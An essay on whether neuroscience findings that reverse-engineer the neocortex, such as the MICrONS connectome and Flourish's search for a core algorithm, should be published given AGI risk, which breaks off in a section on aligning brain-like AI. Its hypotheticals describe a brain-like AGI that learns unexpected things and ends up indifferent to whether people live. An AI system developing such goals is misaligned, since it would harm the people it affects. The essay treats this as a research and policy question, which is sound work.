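# Publishing neuroscience that could advance AGI: what to release and who should decide

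## What reverse-engineering the neocortex means and why publishing it is disputed

Reverse-engineering the neocortex means working out how the outer sheet of the mammalian brain functions, in enough detail to build something that works the same way. The neocortex is central to perception, language, planning and reasoning. Most neuroscientists who study it do so for medical or purely scientific reasons. Some funders and companies are also interested because they expect the brain's way of learning to be a better basis for artificial intelligence (AI) than current methods. If they are right, a neuroscience paper could also be a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

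Researchers disagree about how to handle papers on reverse-engineering the neocortex. Open publication lets other scientists check a result, correct it and use it in medicine. But some people who work on AI safety worry that a design for a very capable learning system may arrive before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. The decision may fall to the author, the head of the laboratory, the funder or the journal editor, and there is no settled rule for which of them should decide.

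### The learning algorithm and what it learns

Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to brain theory, said in the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the neocortex is a sheet of tissue that makes up about 75% of the brain and runs on one very repetitive circuit. Neuroscientists dispute how far the repetition goes, because cortical areas differ in their cells and layering. But if Hawkins is broadly right, the same procedure serves vision, language and planning, and working it out in one small patch of cortex would teach us something about all three.

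That procedure is a learning algorithm, and it is a different thing from the knowledge it produces. David Markowitz, a manager at the US intelligence community's research agency, gave an everyday example in BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence*. A person sees a Segway, the two-wheeled scooter, for the first time and hears its name. After that one look the person will recognise the next Segway that comes along. What the person now knows about Segways is learned content. Whatever turned a single glimpse into lasting knowledge is the learning algorithm, and it would have worked as well on a cello or a tram. Markowitz offered the example in 2018 as something AI could not do, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the distinction still holds. An AI developer has little use for one person's memory of a Segway. A method for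 learning anything from one look would be worth a great deal. (Copying the content as well, so that a program behaves as one particular person would, is a separate project called whole brain emulation.)

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) hypothesizes that few biological details constrain the algorithms the brain could be running. Its argument rests on successful models that leave out most biological detail, including the exact timing of nerve impulses, ion channels, branching dendrites, and glia (brain cells that are not neurons). These models keep simple point-like neurons and the strengths of the connections between them, much like the artificial neural networks behind today's AI. Their success does not prove that the brain makes no use of the omitted details. If the hypothesis holds, though, a correct account of the cortical algorithm could be short, and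 a programmer could apply it without knowing much biology.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, discusses his hypothesis that the whole brain divides into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the parts, such as the cortex, that learn from experience within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives and reward signals, such as hunger and pain. It works roughly like a reward function in AI, the rule that scores what a learning system does and so shapes the goals it develops. Real brains may not divide so cleanly, but the division shows how an engineer could build the learning subsystem in software with no good idea of what should steer it. Byrnes fears that outcome for brain-like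 AGI, meaning AGI whose main algorithms resemble the brain's, whether its builders copied them or reinvented them.

### MICrONS, a public map of mouse cortex

The largest public attempt so far came from Markowitz's agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research that US intelligence services might one day use. Its Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme devoted $100 million and three research teams to studying a single cubic millimetre of brain, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Jacob Vogelstein, who then headed the programme, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning" by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms and computations.

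The programme's own documents support his claim. An archived page, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, lists the brain's learning rules among the things participants would come to understand and use to build more capable algorithms. A later fact sheet, IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022), raises the prospect of human-like performance on difficult inference tasks, including recognising objects in images from sparse data. IARPA's *MICrONS* page gives the practical purpose as closing the gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition. That goal is far short of AGI, but a learning rule good enough to achieve it would not be specific to satellite photographs.

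Researchers first recorded brain activity in one living mouse whose excitatory neurons (the ones that prompt other neurons to fire) carried a protein that glows when the cell is active. The mouse stood or walked on a treadmill with its head fixed in place and watched natural and computer-generated videos, while a two-photon microscope scanned its visual cortex in 14 sessions. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, one of the studies from the programme, reports recordings from an estimated 75,909 separate excitatory neurons. The teams then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes, which can resolve individual synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. Software traced the cells through the stack of images, and people corrected some of the tracing by hand.

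The product is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in all or part of a brain. According to MICrONS Explorer, the project's website, the block measures 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimetres, or about one cubic millimetre. It spans all six layers of the cortex and parts of four visual areas, and it contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The wiring is dense. In a preprint, the MICrONS Consortium, Bodor and colleagues report that one excitatory axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, has a total length of 19 millimetres and 1,893 synapses inside this block. One inhibitory axon formed 10,081 synapses.

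Anyone can download the map. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium's main paper, appeared in *Nature* in April 2025 and offers the data as an open-access resource, with tools for retrieving and analysing them. The data had already been public for four years, although many accounts date the release to the *Nature* paper. The preprint, whose first version dates from 2021, had announced open access, and AI companies had the same access as universities.

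The map's clearest result is that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect with one another. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that this "like-to-like" pattern holds across layers and areas, including in feedback connections. Other studies from the programme catalogued cell types, described how inhibitory cells choose their targets, and examined how neurons combine information from different parts of the visual scene. None of the findings listed in the *Nature* paper's abstract is a learning algorithm, because learning consists of changes in connections over time, and an electron microscope can image a piece of tissue only once, after the animal has died. The map narrows down what the algorithm could be, but somebody still has to infer it. That may happen years later, and the people who do it may have had no part in the decision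 to release the data.

### Flourish, a private search for the same thing

A single company with a similar idea has now raised five times the IARPA budget. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) relayed a report in *Wired* that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, supplied about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included GV (the venture arm of Google's parent company), Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who had earlier created Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported the investor talks five weeks earlier.

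Flourish aims to discover the brain's "core algorithm", a phrase from the company's launch quoted in Amit Chowdhry's *Flourish*. Its selling point is energy efficiency: a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the company hopes to cut AI models' power use by more than a factor of ten. To do this, it plans an in-house neuroscience laboratory with its own electron microscopes, where it will study, among other things, cortical columns, the small vertical groups of neurons that many researchers take to be the repeating unit of the neocortex. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think on 20 watts* adds that Flourish will use connectomics to design new algorithms and architectures, and will leave chip-making to others. The company had no product when that article appeared. According to SiliconANGLE, it expects a breakthrough within five years and wants to put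 a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

These plans are not evidence that a core algorithm exists in a form that a company can find by 2031. MICrONS had similar aims ten years earlier and produced a superb map but no such algorithm. Flourish does change the publication question, because IARPA wanted the MICrONS data to be public, while a company with investors has a strong incentive to keep a valuable algorithm secret. Reporting on the funding round covers money, microscopes and products, but not what Flourish will publish. Commercial secrecy also differs from withholding research for safety, because a company that hides how its algorithm works from competitors still releases the capability if it sells a million devices that run it.

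### Byrnes's decision not to blog about layer 2

Byrnes faced a small version of this choice on his own blog. His post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, online by 13 August 2020, outlined how he thought the neocortex might work. He described it as a huge collection of generative models, each of which predicts either a sensory input or the activity of other models. For example, an active "bird" model weakly predicts that "is flying" will be active too. Models can combine if their predictions are compatible, as those of "purple" and "jar" are but those of "stationary" and "dancing" are not. Perception is a search for the combination that best fits the input, which would explain why a well-camouflaged animal can suddenly become visible after a minute of staring. Byrnes rated his confidence in the post as very low, and in 2023 he added a warning that readers should not assume he still agreed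 with it.

A reader asked Byrnes in the comments whether he had tried some published code for brain-inspired models. Byrnes replied that he had not had time and that he also had another reason to avoid it. If a complete simulator of the neocortex existed today, he expected that people could turn it into an extremely powerful system in years, not decades, but would have only sketchy and unreliable ways of steering it. He thought that having the simulator would not make reliable control much easier to find. He therefore did not want to help reverse-engineer the neocortex until someone had a better plan for what to do if the effort succeeded. Later in the exchange he said that he did have ideas about what the neurons of layer 2, near the surface of the cortex, calculate and how, but that he would not blog about them "on the off chance that I'm actually right".

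Byrnes made the remark lightly, with a smiley face after it, when he was doing this research in his spare time, and he may have written it some months after the post. It still describes the dilemma well. Publishing a right idea about layer 2 might do a lot of harm, while publishing a wrong one would do none, so a better idea strengthens the case for keeping quiet as well as the scientific case for publishing. Byrnes also cannot easily find out whether his idea is right, because the usual way to do that is to show it to people who can test it.

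He did not withhold everything. He thought detailed accounts of what particular neurons compute should be kept private, but that big-picture thinking was more likely to do good, partly because nobody can prepare for brain-like AGI without some idea of what it would be like. He had doubts about sharing even that, because if everyone came to believe that one path led to AGI soon, teams around the world might race down it and neglect safety. A broad argument could create that belief as easily as a technical paper.

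Byrnes also conceded that his silence may make no difference. He wrote that plenty of people were working on the details and, in his opinion, making rapid progress, which he found nerve-wracking. *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif* (Vasilevskaya and Keller, 2026), a recent example from Basel, tests predictive processing, the theory that the cortex constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. The study examined how certain neurons in layers 2 and 3 influence neurons in layer 5. On that theory, the layer 2 and 3 neurons signal the errors, and the layer 5 neurons hold the brain's current picture of the world. The paper is in the open-access journal *eLife*, whose assessment describes the work as fundamental. It addresses the kind of question Byrnes preferred not to discuss and, according to its full title, shortens the list of algorithms the cortex could be running. While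 such papers appear, a blogger's silence may protect very little unless the field would otherwise have taken years to reach his idea.

### How the hazard differs from a pathogen recipe

Two terms from older debates apply here. Research is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and an information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. The standard example of both is a recipe for a dangerous pathogen. Comparing a cortical algorithm to such a recipe helps up to a point, but it misleads about who would do the harm.

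People fear a published pathogen recipe mainly because a terrorist or a hostile state might follow it. Laboratory accidents happen too, but few people have an innocent reason to make the pathogen. Almost everyone who used a published learning algorithm, by contrast, would simply want to make AI work better. The reader who was questioning Byrnes described how this could go wrong. Somebody develops an architecture capable of general intelligence but fails to recognise it, because existing tests measure only narrow tasks. Papers and blog posts make it popular, and the code goes online. Enthusiasts improve it and try it in more realistic settings, with access to websites or in the body of a robot waiter, until they notice that it is learning things they did not expect. A biosecurity officer would first think of keeping the information away from malicious people, but that would not have prevented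 any of this, because nobody in the story means any harm.

A learning algorithm also has more uses than instructions for making a virus. Those instructions yield one virus and perhaps its close relatives, and each person who follows them needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Programmers can copy an algorithm at no cost and put it into systems that have nothing else in common. This can happen quickly. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that Byrnes's post discusses, in 2017 as a method for machine translation, and within a few years developers were using it for chatbots, image generators and the prediction of protein structures. An author who releases a comparable insight from neuroscience cannot foresee most of the systems that will contain it, let alone check what reward function each of them has.

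The comparison with pathogen research also makes the case for restricting publication look stronger than it is. Biologists can estimate how dangerous a new virus is from its relatives and from past outbreaks. No one has built an AGI from a discovery about the cortex, so the case that publishing such a discovery is dangerous assumes that the result is correct, that it would speed up AGI, and that the AGI would be hard to control. The benefits are easier to identify, though many of them require building the same system that causes the worry. A rule as strict as the one for pathogen recipes would therefore hold back much ordinary neuroscience and useful engineering to prevent a harm whose probability nobody can yet measure.

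## Judging whether a result would bring AGI closer

Nobody can yet measure the probability that a discovery about the cortex leads to AGI, but someone publishing a typical neuroscience paper does not need that number. The Transmitter's *What a bird’s-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* describes an analysis that sorted 500,000 papers into 175 clusters, with subjects ranging from the trafficking of AMPA receptors (proteins through which one neuron excites another) to consciousness. Most of those subjects are far from anything a programmer could use. An author can therefore work through a short series of questions, easiest first, and stop as soon as one settles the matter: what kind of result it is, whether it is specific enough to program, whether it supplies something that current AI lacks, who could use it, and how soon others would find it anyway.

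### What kind of result it is

A learning rule deserves the most attention because a developer can apply it to data that no brain has processed. A developer can also use an architecture (the arrangement of parts and the routes signals take between them) directly, but still has to find a way to train it.

| Kind of result | What an AI developer gets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | A procedure for adjusting connections on any data | An architecture, training data and a reward function |
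| Architecture | A plan of the parts and how they exchange signals | A way to train it |
| Wiring map | Limits on which architectures and rules are possible | The step from the map to a rule |
| Recording | Data for testing or tuning a model | A model worth testing |
| Tool | Cheaper or faster maps and recordings | The experiments and a theory to explain them |
| Therapy | Usually nothing directly | Almost everything |

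Recordings are sometimes more useful than their place in the table implies. Finance.ua's *Дослідники використали активність людського мозку, щоб покращити логіку ШІ* reports that researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua University took an open set of brain scans of people solving logic problems and gave the same problems to ten language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then used the patterns of human brain activity to guide slight changes to the models' internal processing. They report that the method helped all ten models, in some experiments by up to 13 percentage points. The method adjusts existing systems on one family of tasks and is far from a new learning algorithm. Still, an author who puts recordings online should not assume that only neuroscientists will use them.

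A working computer model of part of the brain may do little to bring AGI closer, even if it looks alarming. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) announced a model of the macaque visual cortex by Benjamin Cowley, Matthew Smith, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues. They showed monkeys selected natural images, recorded which neurons fired, and trained large AI models until these predicted the responses more than 30% better than competing models. They then compressed the result to about a thousandth of its size, small enough to attach to an email. The model is certainly specific, since anyone can run it, but it describes only what neurons in a mature visual area respond to (one group in the area called V4 prefers dots), not how they came to respond that way. It copies what the brain has already learned, so an AI developer who already has good image recognition gains little from it.

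Studies of cell types are harder to judge, because researchers disagree about how much biological detail matters. If the brain's algorithms depend on few such details, as *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* hypothesizes, a new catalogue of inhibitory neurons is mostly of medical and biological interest. The summary line of Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests the opposite, that the brain's cellular diversity could show how to make AI better. An author cannot settle that dispute but can check whether the paper explains what the new cell type computes or only reports that it exists.

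### Whether a programmer could build it

Neuroscientists have long had evidence that the brain protects some synapses from change once an animal has learned something. That observation is not a program. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned it into one in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The problem they addressed is that a network which learns task A and then task B usually forgets A, because training on B overwrites the connections that A needed. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, changes the quantity that the network tries to minimise while it learns B:

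L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the current strength of connection i, and θ*ᵢ is its strength at the end of task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that connection, and λ sets how much weight the old task gets relative to the new one. The larger Fᵢ is, the more the total rises when the connection moves away from its old value, so training leaves connections with a large Fᵢ roughly where they were, while those with Fᵢ near zero can change freely.

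A competent student can add that formula to an existing network in an afternoon. A reasonable standard for "specific enough" is whether a programmer who has never worked in a neuroscience laboratory could use the paper to write code that learns something. An equation for how a synapse changes would usually meet this standard, while a statement that dendrites "may contribute" to learning would not. Many papers fall in between. The Basel study of layers 2, 3 and 5, for example, reduces the number of candidate algorithms, which saves time for whoever tests the rest, but it doesn't provide a finished one.

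The method also shows why being specific is not enough for a result to bring AGI closer. Kirkpatrick and colleagues published a clear, biologically motivated rule to address a recognised weakness of AI, and many other researchers adopted it. But nearly a decade later, developers still update their largest models mainly by retraining them in bulk.

### Whether AI needs it

A neuroscience result would therefore be valuable if it helped AI learn continually, or learn from less data. A child has heard something like 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently children learn, because they also learn by seeing, touching and asking questions, and they are born with some abilities that evolved. Even so, a learning rule that closed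 a tenth of that gap would interest AI companies.

Anthony Zador, Jean-Marc Fellous, Terrence Sejnowski and others listed more such gaps in an April 2026 paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond*. According to dyb's mocking summary in *Harnad Won*, the gaps include brittleness when conditions change and incompetence in the physical world, where a model that passes the bar exam cannot clear a dinner table. The blogger thinks the paper amounts to a belated concession to an old argument that meaning has to come from contact with the world. The list is still useful to an author sorting papers, as a record of what prominent neuroscientists think AI should take from the brain next.

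Power use needs more care, because a saving may come from the hardware. The brain runs 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections on about 20 watts, according to Monitor's *Živčne procesne enote*. One Nvidia Blackwell chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a large model needs many of them. The largest language models have around a trillion parameters. The magazine warns against taking such comparisons too literally. It also points out that today's chips only simulate a neural network in software, whereas the brain's network is itself the hardware. A paper about building chips more like nerve tissue might therefore help cut electricity bills without making any system more intelligent. It would still help developers run more copies of their existing systems, so it matters to the assessment, but it belongs in a different category from a paper about a better way to learn.

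### Who could use it, and how soon others would find it

The number of people who could exploit a result depends mostly on what else they would need. If a learning rule works only at the scale of a hundred thousand chips, only a few large companies and perhaps some governments could use it, whereas almost anyone could use a rule that works on a single graphics card. Efficiency therefore makes the author's decision harder, because a rule that needs much less data and computing power does more good for small laboratories and hospitals but also lets far more people build whatever it makes possible.

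Publishing a result in a specialist journal does little to keep it from people who work on AI. The Transmitter's survey of half a million papers found that most neuroscience research communities draw on one another's work. The result is therefore likely to reach neighbouring specialisms, where some researchers also work on AI.

The judgment also depends on counterfactual impact, the difference a publication makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a rival would have published the same rule eight months later, the paper can have brought AGI closer by about eight months at most. Scientists often arrive at the same idea independently. Backpropagation, the method by which nearly all modern neural networks learn, is an example. Paul Werbos described it for neural networks in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the group of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey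 Hinton and Ronald Williams each reached it on their own. Keeping any one of those versions secret would have changed little. But the field had neglected Werbos's version for about ten years, so other researchers are not always close to finding or using the same good idea.

An author can look for evidence of how soon someone else would reach the same result. They can check whether there are recent preprints or conference posters on the same question, and whether the result depends on an instrument or a set of recordings that only one laboratory has. If the result came from thinking about public data, such as the MICrONS map, anyone else could do the same thinking. A competitor starting today would probably need several years to match a result that took five years of animal experiments. The author can then use this estimate, as a range in months or years, to calculate the expected effect of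 publishing.

### Two papers put through the questions

Suppose a university laboratory has worked out how certain layer 5 neurons learn new things without losing old ones. The manuscript gives an equation for the change at each synapse. The researchers also built the rule into a small artificial network, which learned fifty tasks one after another, retained all of them, and needed a tenth of the usual number of examples. They plan to post the code with the paper.

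This result is a learning rule, so it can't be dismissed at the start. A programmer could use it the day it is published. It addresses two things that current AI does badly, and it runs on one graphics card, so hundreds of thousands of people could use it. It is less clear how soon others would find it. If two other groups presented partial versions at last year's conference, the laboratory may be ahead by a year at most. If the rule depends on a surprising property of one kind of synapse that nobody else has thought to measure, the lead could be much longer. Most rules that work in small networks fail in large ones, and this one may too, but the paper still warrants a serious discussion before the code goes online.

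A second laboratory, which studies epilepsy, has found that one type of inhibitory cell dies off around the place where seizures begin. It has also found that restoring the lost inhibition with a gene therapy halves the number of seizures in mice. The manuscript includes a library of recordings from the mice.

The main result is a therapy. It contains no learning procedure that anyone could program, so the authors can publish it without assessing it further. The recordings need another check because someone could in principle use them to test theories of how cortical circuits learn. But they come from diseased tissue in mice, similar data are already public, and delay would harm patients, so nothing in the manuscript justifies holding it back.

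Small edits to the first manuscript would change its classification. Without the artificial network, a reader could not tell whether the rule is useful outside the brain, and a developer would have to spend months finding out. If the equation were removed, the paper would report only that some such rule exists. That is a weaker claim, but competitors could still learn from it where to look.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

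All of this assumes that AI developers use what neuroscientists find. The best-known example is the convolutional network, the design behind most image recognition in the 2010s. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one particular place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and in 2012 a much larger one won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

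That history supports the premise but also limits it. An insight from the brain did reach AI, but it took about twenty years to become a program and about fifty to matter commercially. The insight supplied the architecture but not the learning rule, backpropagation, which most neuroscientists doubt the brain uses in that form. For other supposed borrowings, it is unclear which field came first. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing system learned from stored memories of earlier play, which its designers compared to the replay of experiences in the hippocampus. But Long-Ji Lin had used the same technique for learning agents in 1992 because it made learning faster.

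Zador, DiCarlo, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) take a more confident view. In a preprint that appeared in *Nature Communications* the following year, they call neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and propose that faster progress will require investment in basic research in NeuroAI, the field where the two overlap. Their co-authors include Hawkins, LeCun, Sejnowski and Andreas Tolias, who led part of the MICrONS work. The list is impressive, but many of the people on it would receive the funding they recommend. The past successes they can point to are also mostly decades old. A commenter in the forum discussion *The relative importance of existing insights extracted from neuroscience* argues that such insights have steadily become less important relative to other sources of progress. The commenter concedes that much finer measurements of brains, if they arrive in the coming decades,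 could yield a different and more directly useful kind of insight. This concession matters because MICrONS is an early attempt at such measurements.

Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to examine the same question in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, published in The Transmitter on 26 October 2026. A citation analysis treats each reference from a paper in one field to a paper in the other as a link, to show how much passes between the fields and in which direction. Duarte found that the connection is real and gaining momentum but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, such as software for analysing data. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, and he writes that the actual machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience. Duarte works on brain-inspired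 AI and wants the connection to grow, so he had no obvious motive to play it down.

If AI developers mostly cite old ideas, this year's papers are having little effect on this year's models, and a new finding is less likely to turn up soon in an AI product. But the case for caution concerns the rare paper that contains a working algorithm, and an average over thousands of papers is little help in judging that one. And if a company such as Flourish doesn't publish, citations won't show how it uses the papers its staff read.

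The Transmitter published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis, both summarized in one sentence on its *NeuroAI* page. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience and proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, a method it describes as less quantitative. There are many such people. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience shortly before he co-founded DeepMind. David Sussillo, whom Emily Singer interviewed for The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. Someone with that background can apply an idea from the laboratory without citing anything. If people are the main channel, withholding a paper achieves less than it seems to, because the postdoc who did the experiments may join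 an AI company the next year and bring the idea with them.

The other commentary stresses that the absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel purported properties of the brain. The absolute number matters because AI research has grown so fast that even a small share of it is a lot of papers, and a single paper is enough to spread an algorithm. The parallels are weaker evidence, since engineers can arrive at a brain-like solution without studying the brain, and the likeness can be superficial.

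Researchers often call image-recognition networks brain-like because the networks' internal activity can predict how neurons respond to a picture, but a study of vision shows that this resemblance can be superficial. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada tested whether neurons could also predict the networks' activity, as Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports. They recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while two macaques told ten kinds of object apart in 1,320 images. The networks predicted the neurons reasonably well, but the neurons failed to predict many features of the networks. Each monkey's neurons could predict the other's, so the method itself was probably not at fault. Increasing a network's capacity improved its predictions of the neurons but made the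 neurons worse at predicting the network. Networks descended from Hubel and Wiesel's discovery thus seem to solve the task partly by means that the brain may not use.

### How much the brain-like part contributed: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Developers also advertise systems as brain-inspired when the inspiration contributes little. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which connects a slow module for abstract planning to a fast one for detailed computation. They modelled this design on the way different brain regions work at different speeds. With only 27 million parameters, the model solved about 41% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Much larger language models had done worse, and many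 people credited the brain-like design.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, checked the claim and published its results that August as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on puzzles that the developers had not seen, which was still impressive for its size. The foundation then tested which components produced the score. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original without any special tuning. The model also feeds its answer back into itself and revises it several times, a feature that the designers had hardly discussed but that mattered much more. The first revision alone added 13 points. Much of the remaining performance came from training on the demonstration pairs of the puzzles in the evaluation. When the foundation trained the model only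 on those pairs, it still solved 31% of the public puzzles.

Any laboratory can use the replacement test. Researchers who claim that a cortical mechanism improves an artificial network should replace it with an ordinary component of equal size and measure how much performance drops. If the mechanism outperforms its replacement, the result is a much stronger candidate for careful handling than one that is only described in biological terms. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is at most weak evidence against neuroscience as a source of algorithms, because it was based on a loose analogy about timescales rather than a measured circuit.

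The follow-up to this work matters more for judging who could use a published result. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, described a simplified version, the Tiny Recursive Model. She discarded the biological reasoning and one of the two modules, kept the repeated revision, and reported 45% on the same test with 7 million parameters. One researcher had improved on a public release in about four months, using the part its designers had not thought important.

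### If other AI gets there first

If the developers of language models reach AGI before anyone understands the cortex, papers about cortical learning will have had almost no influence on when AGI arrived, and an author who delayed publication for safety's sake will have slowed medicine for nothing. This is the most serious objection to assessing neuroscience papers for their effect on AGI, and it has become stronger because the AI industry is advancing quickly by its own methods and has less reason to wait for a discovery about layer 5 of the cortex. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, the best systems had moved well beyond school competitions to research mathematics and long programming projects. Duarte remarked that same autumn that such achievements owe little to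 neuroscience.

Byrnes disagrees about where those methods lead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicted that language models will level off before they can do everything that makes people so capable, and that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain, will overtake them. His main reason is that language models owe most of their ability to imitating what people have written, whereas humans collectively invented language, science and industry with nobody to imitate. People also keep learning as they work. Spending a year on a hard problem changes a person's brain, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Byrnes accepts that language models are impressive and useful, but denies that developing them further along the same lines will produce AGI.

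More than a year later, progress has not levelled off, and it has been faster than a reader of his essay would probably have expected. His argument about imitation is also somewhat weaker now, because since 2024 developers have increasingly trained models by reward. They let a model try many solutions to a problem and reinforce those that a checker accepts, so the model can discover methods that no human wrote down. His argument about continual learning has held up better. Companies give their models notes, long contexts and searchable files, which partly make up for the inability to keep learning, but a model that truly keeps learning is still a goal for companies such as Flourish.

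Byrnes's prediction is about where language models' progress will end, not how fast it will be, so rapid progress in 2026 cannot refute it. But that gives an author little guidance in the meantime. A fair test would be whether a language model can start an unfamiliar job and steadily improve at it over several months without retraining. If models start to do that, the case for treating cortical learning rules as especially dangerous becomes much weaker.

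The objection is strongest against withholding results that would take many years to use. A wiring map that might yield an algorithm in 2040 is unlikely to affect who builds AGI if language models achieve it in the early 2030s. The objection is weakest against withholding a rule that works now, because developers of language models could adopt it themselves. If the laboratory's layer 5 rule let existing models learn continually, it would speed up the leading developers, even if models based on the cortex never outperformed transformers.

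### What research agents change

AI agents can now do part of the work of turning a paper into a working system. OpenAI's *PaperBench*, published in April 2025, tested whether agents could rebuild the results of 20 machine-learning papers from their text, without the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On a smaller set of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours. Models have since improved so much that these scores are best treated as a starting point. Neuroscience papers are harder to convert because they describe tissue, and the reader must decide which details matter. But an agent can try a hundred interpretations overnight, while a student might try two in a week.

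This leaves less time to react to a dangerous release. Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like approach starts doing anything impressive, it may need no more than 30 person-years of further research, and perhaps almost none, to surpass people in nearly every field. There is little direct evidence for or against this guess. If it is roughly right, a company with thousands of agents could finish the work before outside researchers had read the original paper.

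The same agents make it more likely that somebody finds the rule without the paper. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, changed the programs at random, and kept those that learned best. The search eventually rediscovered small neural networks together with backpropagation. Language models propose much better changes than random mutation does. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combined a language model with automatic scoring of its programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969.

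Searches of this kind need a score that a computer can calculate, such as how many tasks a system remembers after learning fifty in a row. A continual-learning rule is therefore a natural target, and a laboratory that keeps its own version secret may be protecting a lead of months. Agents cannot make mice breed or surgical wounds heal faster, so a finding that depends on years of new measurements will stay difficult to reproduce for longer than one that a reader could derive from public data. An author who estimated in 2024 that rivals were three years behind should redo the estimate before relying on it.

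## Would AI built on the brain's design be hard to align?

After estimating how many months a paper would save, its author still has to ask whether reaching AGI sooner would do any harm. It might be good if brain-like AGI would be easy to align. Byrnes, who has worked on AGI safety since 2019, makes the most detailed argument that it would be hard. He first published the argument as a series of fifteen posts in 2022 and described the latest revision in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026).

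The argument has four steps. The cortex begins with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. Its goals depend on reward signals from other parts of the brain. In people, those signals include innate social drives that make kindness rewarding, and nobody knows how to write such drives as code. A developer who copied the cortex and gave it a simple reward function would therefore get a very capable system that was indifferent to whether people lived or died.

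None of this requires a malicious builder or a demanding standard of alignment. Byrnes would count a machine as aligned if it sincerely wanted only to design a better solar cell and that was what its designers intended.

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

An algorithm learns from scratch if its output is useless until experience has adjusted it, like an artificial neural network that starts with random parameters or a memory that starts empty. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch. This is a stronger claim than saying that the brain can change. A video game keeps a changing record of the player's health and inventory, but nobody would call that learning, and Byrnes thinks some changes in the brain are similar.

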